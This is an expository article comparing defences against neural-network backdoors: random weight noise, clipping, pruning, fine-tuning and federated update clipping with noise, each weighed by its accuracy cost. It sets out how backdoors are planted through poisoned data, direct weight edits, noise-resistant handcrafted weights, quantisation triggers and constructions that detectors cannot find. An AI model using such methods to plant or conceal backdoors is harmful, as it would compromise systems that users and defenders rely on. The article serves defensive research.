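# Weight-perturbation defences against neural network backdoors, compared with pruning, retraining and model diversity by accuracy cost

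## What a backdoor is and what a defender can change

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or feature. On every other input the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In weight perturbation, the defender changes the numbers inside the network, at random or by optimisation, hoping to break the hidden behaviour before the useful behaviour. The main alternatives are to prune parts of the network, retrain it, or use several different networks at once. Any of these defences can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a defender has to weigh the hidden behaviour removed against the accuracy lost.

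The word trojan comes from older computer security. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares a trojaned network, which keeps its performance on clean inputs, to a computer that keeps working well while a trojan runs in the background.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

A network that classifies images is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer $i$ this is

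$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a$ stands for the activations, $w$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases and $\phi$ for the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score for each possible label. These scores are the logits, and the label with the highest logit is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the answers on a large set of labelled examples are mostly right. What comes out is a list of numbers, often millions of them, and nothing in the list marks which numbers serve which purpose.

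Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how easily a network can be given a second purpose. Their network sorted pictures of American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training data and labelled them as speed limits. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants. Ordinary training on the mixed data was enough to make the network connect the two.

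The backdoored network labelled 89.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also labelled 90.3% of stop signs that had a yellow square on them as speed limits. When the trigger was a small picture of a flower, average accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than that of the network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

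In a closely related network, which gave images containing a yellow square a random wrong label, they also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) that were active only when the trigger was present. If a backdoor occupies particular neurons and weights, a defender may be able to damage those and spare the rest. This has largely worked against the simple BadNets attack. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 16 defences against 12 attacks and found that most of the defences dealt with BadNets easily. But in tests by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, one defence left the same attack working on 93.8% of triggered images.

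### Poisoned data and edited weights

The attacker planted the traffic-sign backdoor by altering the training data, a method called poisoning. Poisoning requires access to only some of the training examples, not to the network. In the simplest version, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, as the stop signs did. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker changes only the images and leaves the labels correct, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot. An attacker can also tamper with the training code, but training still sets the weights.

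The other way to insert a backdoor is to change the weights directly. This suits an attacker who supplies the finished network or can access the server that hosts it. The attacker doesn't have to give the defender any poisoned examples, so a search through the training data would find nothing.

How a backdoor was inserted matters to a defender who plans to perturb the weights. When an attacker poisons the training data, the training algorithm determines the size and position of the weight changes that make up the backdoor, whereas an attacker who edits the weights directly can choose both with a particular defence in mind.

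In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) added backdoors to trained text classifiers while limiting how much each weight could change. With a limit of 0.01 per weight, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 92% and 100% of triggered sentences, on tasks where guessing gives about 50%. The total change was between 0.5% and 2.4% of the overall size of the weights. A backdoor of this kind consists of many tiny changes that work together, and random noise of similar size could plausibly disrupt them.

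Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) made that argument in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, then built the opposite kind of backdoor. They altered a small share of the weights by large amounts, partly so that the backdoor would withstand noise. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, increasing it until the network lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. The backdoor still worked on at least 98% of triggered images in every network they tried. Clipping, which limits every weight to a set maximum size, was somewhat more effective, but the backdoor still worked on at least 86% of triggered images.

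If a defence works on networks backdoored through poisoned training data, that is only weak evidence that it will work on networks whose weights were edited directly. The first thing to check in a test of weight noise is therefore how the backdoor was inserted.

### Counting images

Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) measure how a network with a backdoor behaves. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the network gives the target label. Inputs from the target class are excluded because that label is correct for them. If the target label is "speed limit", for example, a picture of a speed-limit sign should get that label with or without a trigger sticker. On a test with ten equally common classes, including such pictures would give an accurate network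 with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%.

A defence's accuracy cost is the model's clean accuracy before the defence minus its clean accuracy afterwards, in percentage points. The accuracy budget is the largest accuracy cost the defender will accept, often 5 points in published tests.

A German traffic-sign collection that Wu and colleagues use has 43 classes and 12,630 test images. A standard network trained on clean data classifies 98.11% of them correctly, or 12,391 images. Suppose that a backdoored network does equally well, and that after some defence it gets 11,900 right, or 94.22%. The accuracy cost is 3.89 points, within a budget of 5. Suppose also that 630 of the test images already show the target sign, which leaves 12,000 on which to paste the trigger. If the network gives the target label to 11,640 of these triggered images before the defence and 1,200 afterwards, the ASR falls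 from 97% to 10%.

| Invented example | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images labelled correctly, of 12,630 | 12,391 (98.11%) | 11,900 (94.22%) |
| Triggered images given the target label, of 12,000 | 11,640 (97%) | 1,200 (10%) |

This may be a good trade, but the network now makes 730 mistakes on clean images, about three times the 239 it made before. A five-point drop in accuracy matters much more for a network that starts at 98% than for one that starts at 70%.

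A low ASR does not mean that triggered images get the right label. Of the 10,800 that did not get the target label, perhaps 9,600 got the correct one and 1,200 got some other wrong label. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true label, which would be 80% in this example. A perfect score is not a realistic expectation, because a sticker can also confuse a network without a backdoor. In the BadNets experiments, such a network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the test signs carried a yellow square.

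Clean accuracy is an average, so it can fall only slightly even when accuracy on one class falls a lot. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy dropped by 2.9 points, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs dropped by 12 points. A defence could do similar damage to a single class without exceeding its accuracy budget.

Researchers can compute the ASR because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. A defender in the field usually doesn't know the trigger, the target label or whether a backdoor exists, and so can measure only clean accuracy. Defenders therefore often perturb the weights more and more until the accuracy budget is used up, hoping that the backdoor is removed before then. Hong and colleagues ran their noise test this way.

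Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Readers cannot work out the accuracy cost of the defences in the other papers.

### What the defender has to work with

The choice of defence depends heavily on what the defender has access to. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies defences partly by the stage of model development at which they apply, and partly by whether the defender has the training data or only the deployed model. Most research addresses the second case; Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of defences act on a network after training.

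In the most limited case, the defender has a downloaded network and no data. The defender can still add an independent random number to each weight, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing σ is harder, because the defender has no examples on which to measure how the noise affects accuracy.

Most published defences also assume a clean set of trusted, unpoisoned examples, often 1 to 5% of the size of the training data. With a clean set, the defender can look for the weights a backdoor depends on by using adversarial weight perturbation, an optimised search for the most damaging weight change within a size limit. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then trains the network a little further. Fine-tuning does only the further training.

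A small clean set also makes it harder for the defender to measure lost accuracy. The German traffic-sign collection has 39,209 training images, so a 1% clean set holds 392. An accuracy near 95% measured on 392 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which makes it hard to tell a one-point drop in accuracy from a two-point drop. The source of the clean set is also disputed. Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume access to clean examples from the original training data, and they suggest that defences use new examples of the same kind instead.

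Some defenders have the full training data and can search it for poisoned examples. Those who also control training can retrain the network from scratch, but this takes a lot of computation and helps only if the search worked, because retraining on the same poisoned data would put the backdoor back. A buyer with several suppliers can instead use model diversification, which means running several networks that differ in data, training or origin, so that one backdoor does not control the answer.

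Customers who can use a model only through an online service cannot change its weights. They can screen their inputs or compare the model's answers with those of another supplier's model, but they need a copy of the network to perturb its weights, prune it or control how it is fine-tuned.

### Why treat a network without testing it first

Detectors catch many ordinary backdoors, but no detector can catch them all if some widely held assumptions in cryptography are correct. A defender who disturbs the weights only after finding a backdoor may therefore leave others in place.

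*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imagines a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns a network that passes every accuracy test, but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The paper proves that if the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any network, and no efficient test will find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree. (A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.) If the bank can also read all the weights, the proof covers only certain simple networks built on random features, where the firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. For those networks, no efficient test can tell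 the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to practical image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. This weakens the objection, fair for several years, that nobody deploys networks of that second kind. The paper proves that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as deciding whether a mass of random-looking numbers contains a faint pattern in an unknown direction, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images. Across all the paper's experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

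The proof may not apply to networks produced by ordinary training, because it compares the backdoored network with slightly noisy copies of a clean network. The backdoor also reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a loss at the upper end of that range.

What a defender can do also depends on how the backdoor was installed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned data cannot have this sort of cryptographic protection. The network has to learn the trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could therefore learn the same rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the theorem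 covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and it assumes a supply of labelled triggered examples that few defenders have.

The cryptographic results therefore apply to backdoors that enter through the weights or the randomness of training, and a defender who receives a finished network from a stranger cannot rule those out. Choudhary and colleagues, like the 2022 paper, conclude that research should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them first.

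*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. In the paper's arithmetic example, a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers on an unknown 15% of its inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The program now works on random inputs instead of the pair an attacker may have prepared. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone learning which inputs cause the faults.

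Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods remove backdoors from some machine-learning models, but only where the true labels nearly follow a suitable mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. This guarantee does not extend to photographs of traffic signs. Adding noise to the weights of a trained network also aims to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, but the evidence for this method is experimental.

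The comparison with handwashing also depends on the treatment being harmless, and weight perturbation often lowers accuracy. If a defender treats every network and only one in a hundred has a backdoor, the other ninety-nine lose accuracy without any benefit. How a defence affects clean networks is therefore one of the first things this defender needs to know, but Abad and colleagues found that most papers on defences do not discuss it.

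## Adding random noise to the weights of a finished model

Adding random noise is the simplest weight perturbation and requires only the network and a source of random numbers. It can help only if the backdoor is more sensitive to changes in the weights than the network's useful behaviour is. It has worked against one kind of backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but in most published tests the network loses accuracy well before the backdoor stops working.

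### Choosing how much noise to add

Let $w$ be the list of all the weights in the network. The defender draws an equally long list of random numbers,

$$\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and uses $w + \varepsilon$ in place of $w$. The notation stands for independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, about two thirds of which lie between −σ and σ.

To choose σ, the defender starts with a value too small to have any effect and raises it step by step. Two draws with the same σ can damage a network by different amounts, so at each step the defender tests several noisy copies on the clean set and averages their accuracy. The search ends at the largest σ for which the average drop in clean accuracy stays within the budget. A researcher who knows the trigger can then also measure the copies' average ASR.

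The average attack success rate (ASR) across noisy copies can mislead, because a defender deploys only one copy. All the triggered images contain the same pattern. If this makes their activations similar late in the network, a single draw of noise will break the backdoor on nearly all of them or on hardly any. An average ASR of 50% could therefore mean that the backdoor is almost gone from half the copies and almost intact in the rest. The defender can pick the copy with the best clean accuracy, but can't pick the one with the lowest ASR without having the trigger.

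Using noise with the same standard deviation σ for the whole network is simple but somewhat arbitrary, because layers differ in scale. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In these networks, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doesn't change the output. But it makes noise with a fixed σ half as large relative to the first layer's weights and twice as large relative to the second's. A defender can avoid this by scaling σ to each layer, for example by setting it to a tenth of the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

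The defender also has to choose which layers to add noise to. Noise in an early layer passes through every later layer and may grow on the way. Noise in the last layer alone usually reduces accuracy less, but it leaves the neurons that respond to the trigger intact and changes only how the network uses their output.

The defender can add the noise once and save the result, or draw fresh noise for every input. With fresh noise, the same image may get different labels each time, so the defender usually takes a vote among many noisy copies of the model, which makes this method more like using several models.

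Weight clipping is a related treatment without any randomness. The defender picks a limit $c$ and replaces each weight by

$$w' = \max(-c, \min(c, w)).$$

Clipping caps the absolute value of each weight, usually at a fraction of the largest absolute weight. If the largest is 1.0 and the fraction is one half, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and a weight of −0.3 is unchanged. Clipping targets backdoors that rely on a few unusually large weights, whereas noise targets those that consist of many small changes. Both methods need data only to measure how much they reduce accuracy.

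### Which behaviour breaks first

Whether noise changes an answer depends on how far ahead the winning label is. This is easiest to calculate for the last layer, which receives a list of activations $h$ from the layer before it and computes the logit of label $k$ as

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the set of weights belonging to that label. Suppose that label $a$ beats label $b$, and call the difference $m = z_a - z_b$ the margin. When the defender adds noise to the weights, the margin becomes

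$$m' = m + (\varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b) \cdot h.$$

The product $\varepsilon_a \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is itself Gaussian. Its standard deviation is $\sigma \lVert h \rVert$, where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The same holds for $\varepsilon_b \cdot h$. Subtracting one from the other doubles the variance, so the change in the margin has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,\lVert h \rVert$. The answer flips from $a$ to $b$ if the change takes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

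$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}\,\lVert h \rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $x$.

For a given σ, how easily the noise changes a prediction depends only on the margin divided by $\lVert h \rVert$. The backdoor fails before clean accuracy drops only if this ratio is smaller for triggered images than for ordinary ones.

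In this example, $\lVert h \rVert = 10$ for every image, clean images have a margin of 2, and there are two possible backdoors, a weak one with a margin of 0.5 and a strong one with a margin of 8. The standard deviation of the change in the margin is 0.71 at σ = 0.05 and 2.83 at σ = 0.2.

| Invented example | Chance of a flip at σ = 0.05 | Chance of a flip at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak backdoor, margin 0.5 | 24% | 43% |
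| Clean image, margin 2 | 0.2% | 24% |
| Strong backdoor, margin 8 | practically none | 0.2% |

At σ = 0.05, noise changes the network's answer about a hundred times as often on images that trigger the weak backdoor as on clean images, but the backdoor still works in three out of four noise draws. At σ = 0.2, the network misclassifies about a quarter of clean images, while the strong backdoor still works almost every time.

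A defender willing to lose 5 points of clean accuracy could raise σ to about 0.086, where 5% of the clean answers flip. The weak backdoor would then fail in 34% of draws and the strong one in almost none. Noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it, so with only two labels the chance of a flip never exceeds one half at any σ. With ten labels, extreme noise reduces both clean accuracy and ASR to about 10% on average. Noise alone can therefore remove a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy only when the backdoor's margin is far smaller than the clean margins.

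Real images have a wide range of margins, and the noise first flips the correct answers on clean images with the smallest margins. A trigger may also change $\lVert h \rVert$. If it produces strong activations that raise $\lVert h \rVert$ from 10 to 40, a backdoor with a margin of 8 has a ratio of 0.2, the same as the clean images in the example.

Adding noise to every layer also changes $h$, so the formula is no longer exact. For small σ, replacing $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert h \rVert$ with the length of the margin's gradient gives a good approximation. This length measures how sensitive the margin is to changes in all the weights together. The backdoor still fails first only if it has the smaller ratio.

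An attacker has good reason to give a backdoor a large margin. Training on poisoned data may produce one anyway, because a fixed pattern in the corner of an image is easier to learn than the difference between a deer and a horse.

### Backdoors made to withstand noise

The handmade backdoors of Hong and colleagues, which survived both noise and clipping, are examples of the strong kind. The attack makes the trigger strongly favour the target label but keeps the changed weights within their layer's normal range, so there are no obvious outliers to clip.

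The noise test covered 15 combinations of network, dataset and trigger, from small networks that classify handwritten digits to a large one that classifies faces. For each backdoored network, the researchers raised the noise level σ from 0.01 to 5.0, repeated the sweep five times and averaged the results. At a 5% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99% over the 15 cases and was exactly 100% in eight. For clipping, they tried limits from the largest weight down to a tenth of it, and ASR averaged 94%.

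Hong and colleagues also tried fine-tuning for five epochs, or passes through the data, and fine-pruning. For fine-pruning, they removed filters, the pattern detectors of a convolutional network, until clean accuracy had fallen by 5%. They tested all four defences on six of the convolutional networks, two that read house numbers in street photographs from the SVHN dataset and four that classified CIFAR-10 images.

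| ASR of handmade backdoors after each defence | Two SVHN networks | Four CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 98–99% | 98–100% |
| Clipping | 88–90% | 97–100% |
| Fine-tuning | 97–98% | 88–95% |
| Fine-pruning | 89–96% | 81–90% |

None of the four methods would satisfy a defender, and noise was the least effective. Fine-tuning reduced ASR further on the CIFAR-10 networks and often raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it. Hong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning would always succeed if it went on long enough, because it would then amount to training a new network.

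The tests of fine-tuning and fine-pruning also included networks backdoored through poisoned data. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was higher for the handmade backdoor in nine of 12 comparisons, higher for the poisoned one in one, and the same for both in two. After fine-pruning, ASR was 9 to 27 points higher for the handmade backdoors on SVHN, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10.

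Hong and colleagues tested noise and clipping only on the handmade backdoors. Their results therefore show that an attacker can build a backdoor that survives noise, but not whether noise would have removed an ordinary one. The margin formula suggests that such an attack is hard to counter, since an attacker who edits the weights can aim for a larger margin. The researchers conclude more broadly that no defence will remove every possible backdoor from a finished network. They would prefer suppliers to provide cryptographic proof that the network was trained as agreed, though they say this is difficult to do efficiently.

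### Do small weight changes disappear more easily?

Hong and colleagues expect random noise to remove backdoors made of many small weight changes, like those of Garg and colleagues, but did not test this.

The original results give some support to this idea. When Garg and colleagues tightened the limit on each weight's change from 0.01 to 0.005, attack success rates fell to between 72% and 98%. At 0.001 they were between 52% and 59%, barely better than guessing. A backdoor that stops working when its changes shrink slightly may have little margin, in which case noise would break it easily.

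But the size of the changes is a poor guide to the size of the margin, because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an optimiser can make all its changes push in the same direction. Suppose the list $h$ in the earlier example has 512 equal entries. Raising each of the target label's weights by 0.01 and lowering each of the competing label's weights by the same amount shifts the margin by about 4.5. Random noise with σ = 0.01 typically shifts it by about 0.14, roughly 32 times less.

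If the triggered image began with a margin of 2 in favour of its true label, the edited network would give the target label a margin of about 2.5. That is more than the clean margin of 2, so noise would damage the clean answers first, even though no weight moved by more than 0.01. A real attacker cannot reach this maximum, because the same edits must not change the answers on ordinary images. The example shows only that small weight changes are not necessarily fragile.

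Data poisoning can also create backdoors with only small changes to the weights. According to *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021), some data-poisoning attacks, including BadNets, meet the conditions for a working backdoor to exist close to a network's original weights. Some weight-editing attacks add noise themselves. The backdoor built by Choudhary and colleagues includes Gaussian noise in the weights it changes, because the proof that it is undetectable requires that noise, and the backdoor still works.

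### A backdoor that a little noise did remove

Plain noise has had its clearest success against an unusual attack that exploits quantisation, the conversion of a network's weights to 8-bit whole numbers. Developers often do this to save memory before putting a network on a phone or a small device. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the full-precision network, where tests cannot find it, and becomes active when the user rounds the weights. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on less than 1% of images before rounding and on more than 99% afterwards.

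The backdoor is held in tiny weight changes, as the harmless and harmful versions differ by at most half a rounding step per weight. The researchers added a little Gaussian noise to both networks just before rounding. The noise moved stored values to their neighbours, for example from 54 to 53 or 55, and almost never further. This disrupted the backdoor and hardly changed clean accuracy. The defence needed no training and no knowledge of the trigger, and the paper recommends it as a practical precaution.

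When the researchers increased the noise further, the backdoor reappeared, even in the full-precision network. The attacker had planted an ordinary backdoor through poisoned data and then concealed it with slight adjustments to the weights, and moderate noise cancelled those adjustments. ASR fell again only when the noise was large enough to also cause a marked drop in clean accuracy.

The usual way of choosing σ is to raise the noise until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. This would overshoot the values that worked, because clean accuracy stayed almost constant while the backdoor disappeared and returned. Someone who is about to quantise a downloaded network should therefore add only enough noise to move the stored values by about one step.

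The backdoor that reappeared was an ordinary one, produced by poisoned training data, and it withstood noise until the noise also began to degrade the network's useful behaviour.

### Noise against ordinary poisoned backdoors

There is little direct evidence on whether plain noise removes backdoors planted through poisoned training data, although this is the most studied source of backdoors. The main test is in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which used noise as a baseline for another defence.

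They put a white block in the corner of 10% of the training images, gave those images the target label, and trained two networks on the modified data. They did this for two common convolutional network designs, VGG and ResNet, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They then added noise to each network, setting the standard deviation σ for each weight to the difference between its values in the two networks. If a weight was 0.3 in one network and 0.1 in the other, σ was 0.2. They averaged the results over 50 draws.

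| After noise, for the two networks of each kind | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 21% and 24% | 97% and 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12% and 10% | 95% and 97% |
| SVHN, VGG | 22% and 16% | 79% and 62% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 13% and 11% | 51% and 42% |

Before the noise was added, the VGG networks classified 85% and 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The noise made all eight networks useless, but the trigger often still produced the target label. Zhao and colleagues also made 1,000 noisy versions of one backdoored network to see whether any would happen to combine high accuracy with a low ASR. The versions had low clean accuracy and high ASR, and the researchers concluded that finding a good one by chance was unlikely, if not impossible.

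Two problems limit what this result shows. The noisy ResNets scored close to 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100% ASR, which is what a network would score if it gave every image the target label. They may have stopped responding to the trigger and given the target label most of the time. Ruling this out would require knowing how often they gave that label to clean images. The noise was also far larger than any defender would use, since two separately trained networks can have very different weights. A test with one large σ does not show how well a σ small enough to keep the accuracy loss within 5 points would work.

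The same noise had more effect on an attack that edited the weights directly to make a network misclassify chosen images. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 18% and 36%. This fits the idea that some weight edits are more fragile than a backdoor created by data poisoning. But the attack targeted only four images and used no trigger, and the noise reduced clean accuracy to between 10% and 37%.

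Zhao and colleagues had much better results when they chose the direction of the weight change. Using 2,500 clean images, they fitted a curve of high-accuracy weights between two backdoored VGG networks. A network one tenth of the way along the curve classified 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and had an attack success rate of 1.1%.

No published test seems to show plain noise removing an ordinary poisoned backdoor at a low accuracy cost. Some later work uses noise only to prepare a network for further repair. *PBP* (2024), a defence for networks that detect malicious software, first adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, then trains the network in a way that reverses changes in the neurons linked to the backdoor. It adds the noise because fine-tuning on clean data alone often led back to the backdoored behaviour. Starting from noisy weights forces the training to make large changes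 throughout the network. Any success of the combined method would therefore be only partly due to the noise.

### When the trigger also fools a clean network

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent test in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Their attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart, and the trigger is a faint pattern that pushes an image along that direction. They planted these backdoors in ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and in a vision transformer, using images from CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Each of the 16 backdoors was meant to make the network classify images of one class as another, such as ships as trucks. The results are averages over ten repetitions.

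For the noise defence, Eggen and colleagues raised σ from 0.001 towards 5, allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most 5%, and averaged five runs. For clipping, they used the tightest limit that kept the fall in accuracy within the same 5%. They also pruned the networks until accuracy had fallen by more than 5%. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual class pairs.

| Average over class pairs | ASR, all 16 pairs | ASR, eight ResNet18 pairs | Accuracy cost, ResNet18 |
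|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 93% | 92% | – |
| After noise | 83% | 82% | 3.6 points |
| After clipping | 82% | 76% | 2.9 points |
| After pruning | 88% | 89% | 6.1 points |
| Clean network, same triggers | 53% | 49% | – |

On the ResNet18 networks, clipping was the most effective of the three defences and reduced accuracy the least, while pruning was the least effective and reduced it the most. On handmade backdoors, by contrast, pruning followed by fine-tuning was more effective than noise. Inserting the backdoor had already lowered the ResNet18 networks' clean accuracy by about 4 points on average, which a defender would miss by measuring only the loss caused by the defence. The total loss after noise was nearly 8 points.

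The last row of the table shows that the same triggers worked on 53% of images in networks with no backdoor. A small, optimised pattern can make an ordinary network mistake one class for another, and these triggers do this to some extent without a backdoor. The backdoor raised the ASR by 40 points, from 53% to 93%, and noise removed 10 of those points, about a quarter. Removing the backdoor completely would still leave an ASR of around 53%, so a defence against this attack should be judged against that figure rather than zero.

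The comparison is still approximate because Eggen and colleagues did not report how well the triggers worked on clean networks with the same noise added. The noise might weaken the effect a trigger has on a clean network as well as the backdoor.

The average also hides large differences. In one ResNet18 experiment, the trigger was meant to make the network classify erythroblasts (immature red blood cells) as basophils (white blood cells). Noise reduced ASR from 90% to 55% and clipping reduced it to 54%. ASR alone would suggest that both defences failed more than half the time, but it was 49% even on a clean network, so almost all of the backdoor's effect had gone. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points after noise and 1 point after clipping.

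A trigger meant to make the vision transformer classify basophils as eosinophils, another type of white blood cell, succeeded 89% of the time on the backdoored network. It never worked on the clean network, so the backdoor accounted for the entire success rate. The rate was 93% after adding noise and 92% after clipping, so neither defence reduced the backdoor's effect.

Clipping worked better than noise against one ResNet18 backdoor on tissue samples. The trigger, which made the network mistake lymphocytes for debris, worked on 88% of images before any defence, 68% after noise and 35% after clipping. In a clean network, it worked on 27%. This backdoor presumably depended more on large weights than most of the others did, but a defender could not have known that in advance.

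Eggen and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks for five epochs, with and without pruning them first, and again most of the attacks' effect remained. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors. This detector searches for a small pattern that sends images of every class to one label, whereas each of these backdoors was designed for only one class.

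## Clipping, noise and voting in federated training

In federated training, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current weights to some participants. Each one trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model. It never receives the training data, so a malicious participant can train on poisoned examples, edit its weights directly, or enlarge its update so that averaging doesn't dilute it.

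Noise is more likely to work during federated training than on a finished model, where the backdoor may already be as strong as the attacker wanted. Before adding noise, the server can limit the norm of each update (its length as a vector). If the server averages 30 updates and limits each to a norm of 3, one attacker can shift the average by at most 0.1 per round, and the noise only has to hide that shift. Honest participants also keep training afterwards, which repairs some of the damage from the noise and may weaken the backdoor. But the limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part in many rounds can build a backdoor from small shifts.

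### Clipping updates and adding weak noise

The combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, a way of training a model so that it reveals very little about any one participant's data. In early tests, this combination was a poor defence against backdoors. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

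A defender who is worried only about backdoors may need much less noise than privacy requires. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this idea under the name "weak" differential privacy. The server first shortens any update $\Delta$ that exceeds a limit $S$:

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta \rVert / S)}.$$

If the norm limit is 3, the server halves an update with a norm of 6 and leaves one with a norm of 2 unchanged. It then adds a little Gaussian noise.

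The test used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the network classify 7s written by certain people as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. Limiting update norms to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding noise weakened the attack further, again with little effect on accuracy. Sun and colleagues offered no rule for choosing the limit or the noise level.

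Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, adapted this set-up and extended it to other data. On the digits, the trigger was a single white pixel. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the network to classify red cars as cats. The researchers also tried full differential privacy, in which the server adds enough noise to protect participants' data.

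| One attacker in each round | Backdoor success, digits | Clean accuracy, digits | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping | 37% | about 90% | 26% | little changed |
| Clipping and weak noise | 16% | about 90% | 14% | little changed |
| Full differential privacy | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |

The clipping limit was 5 for the digits and 10 for CIFAR-10. When Naseri and colleagues tightened the limit for the digits to 3, without adding noise, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7%. This was almost as good as full differential privacy, and accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 14. A well-chosen limit can therefore provide most of the protection without noise, but a server that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether its limit is tight enough.

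Both methods did worse when half of the 100 participants were malicious. On the digits, clipping reduced the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 47% and lowered accuracy by 5 points. Adding weak noise reduced the success rate only to 42% and increased the total accuracy loss to 12 points. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate from 85% to 68% and lowered accuracy by 8 points. Adding noise reduced the success rate to 60% and increased the total accuracy loss to 11 points.

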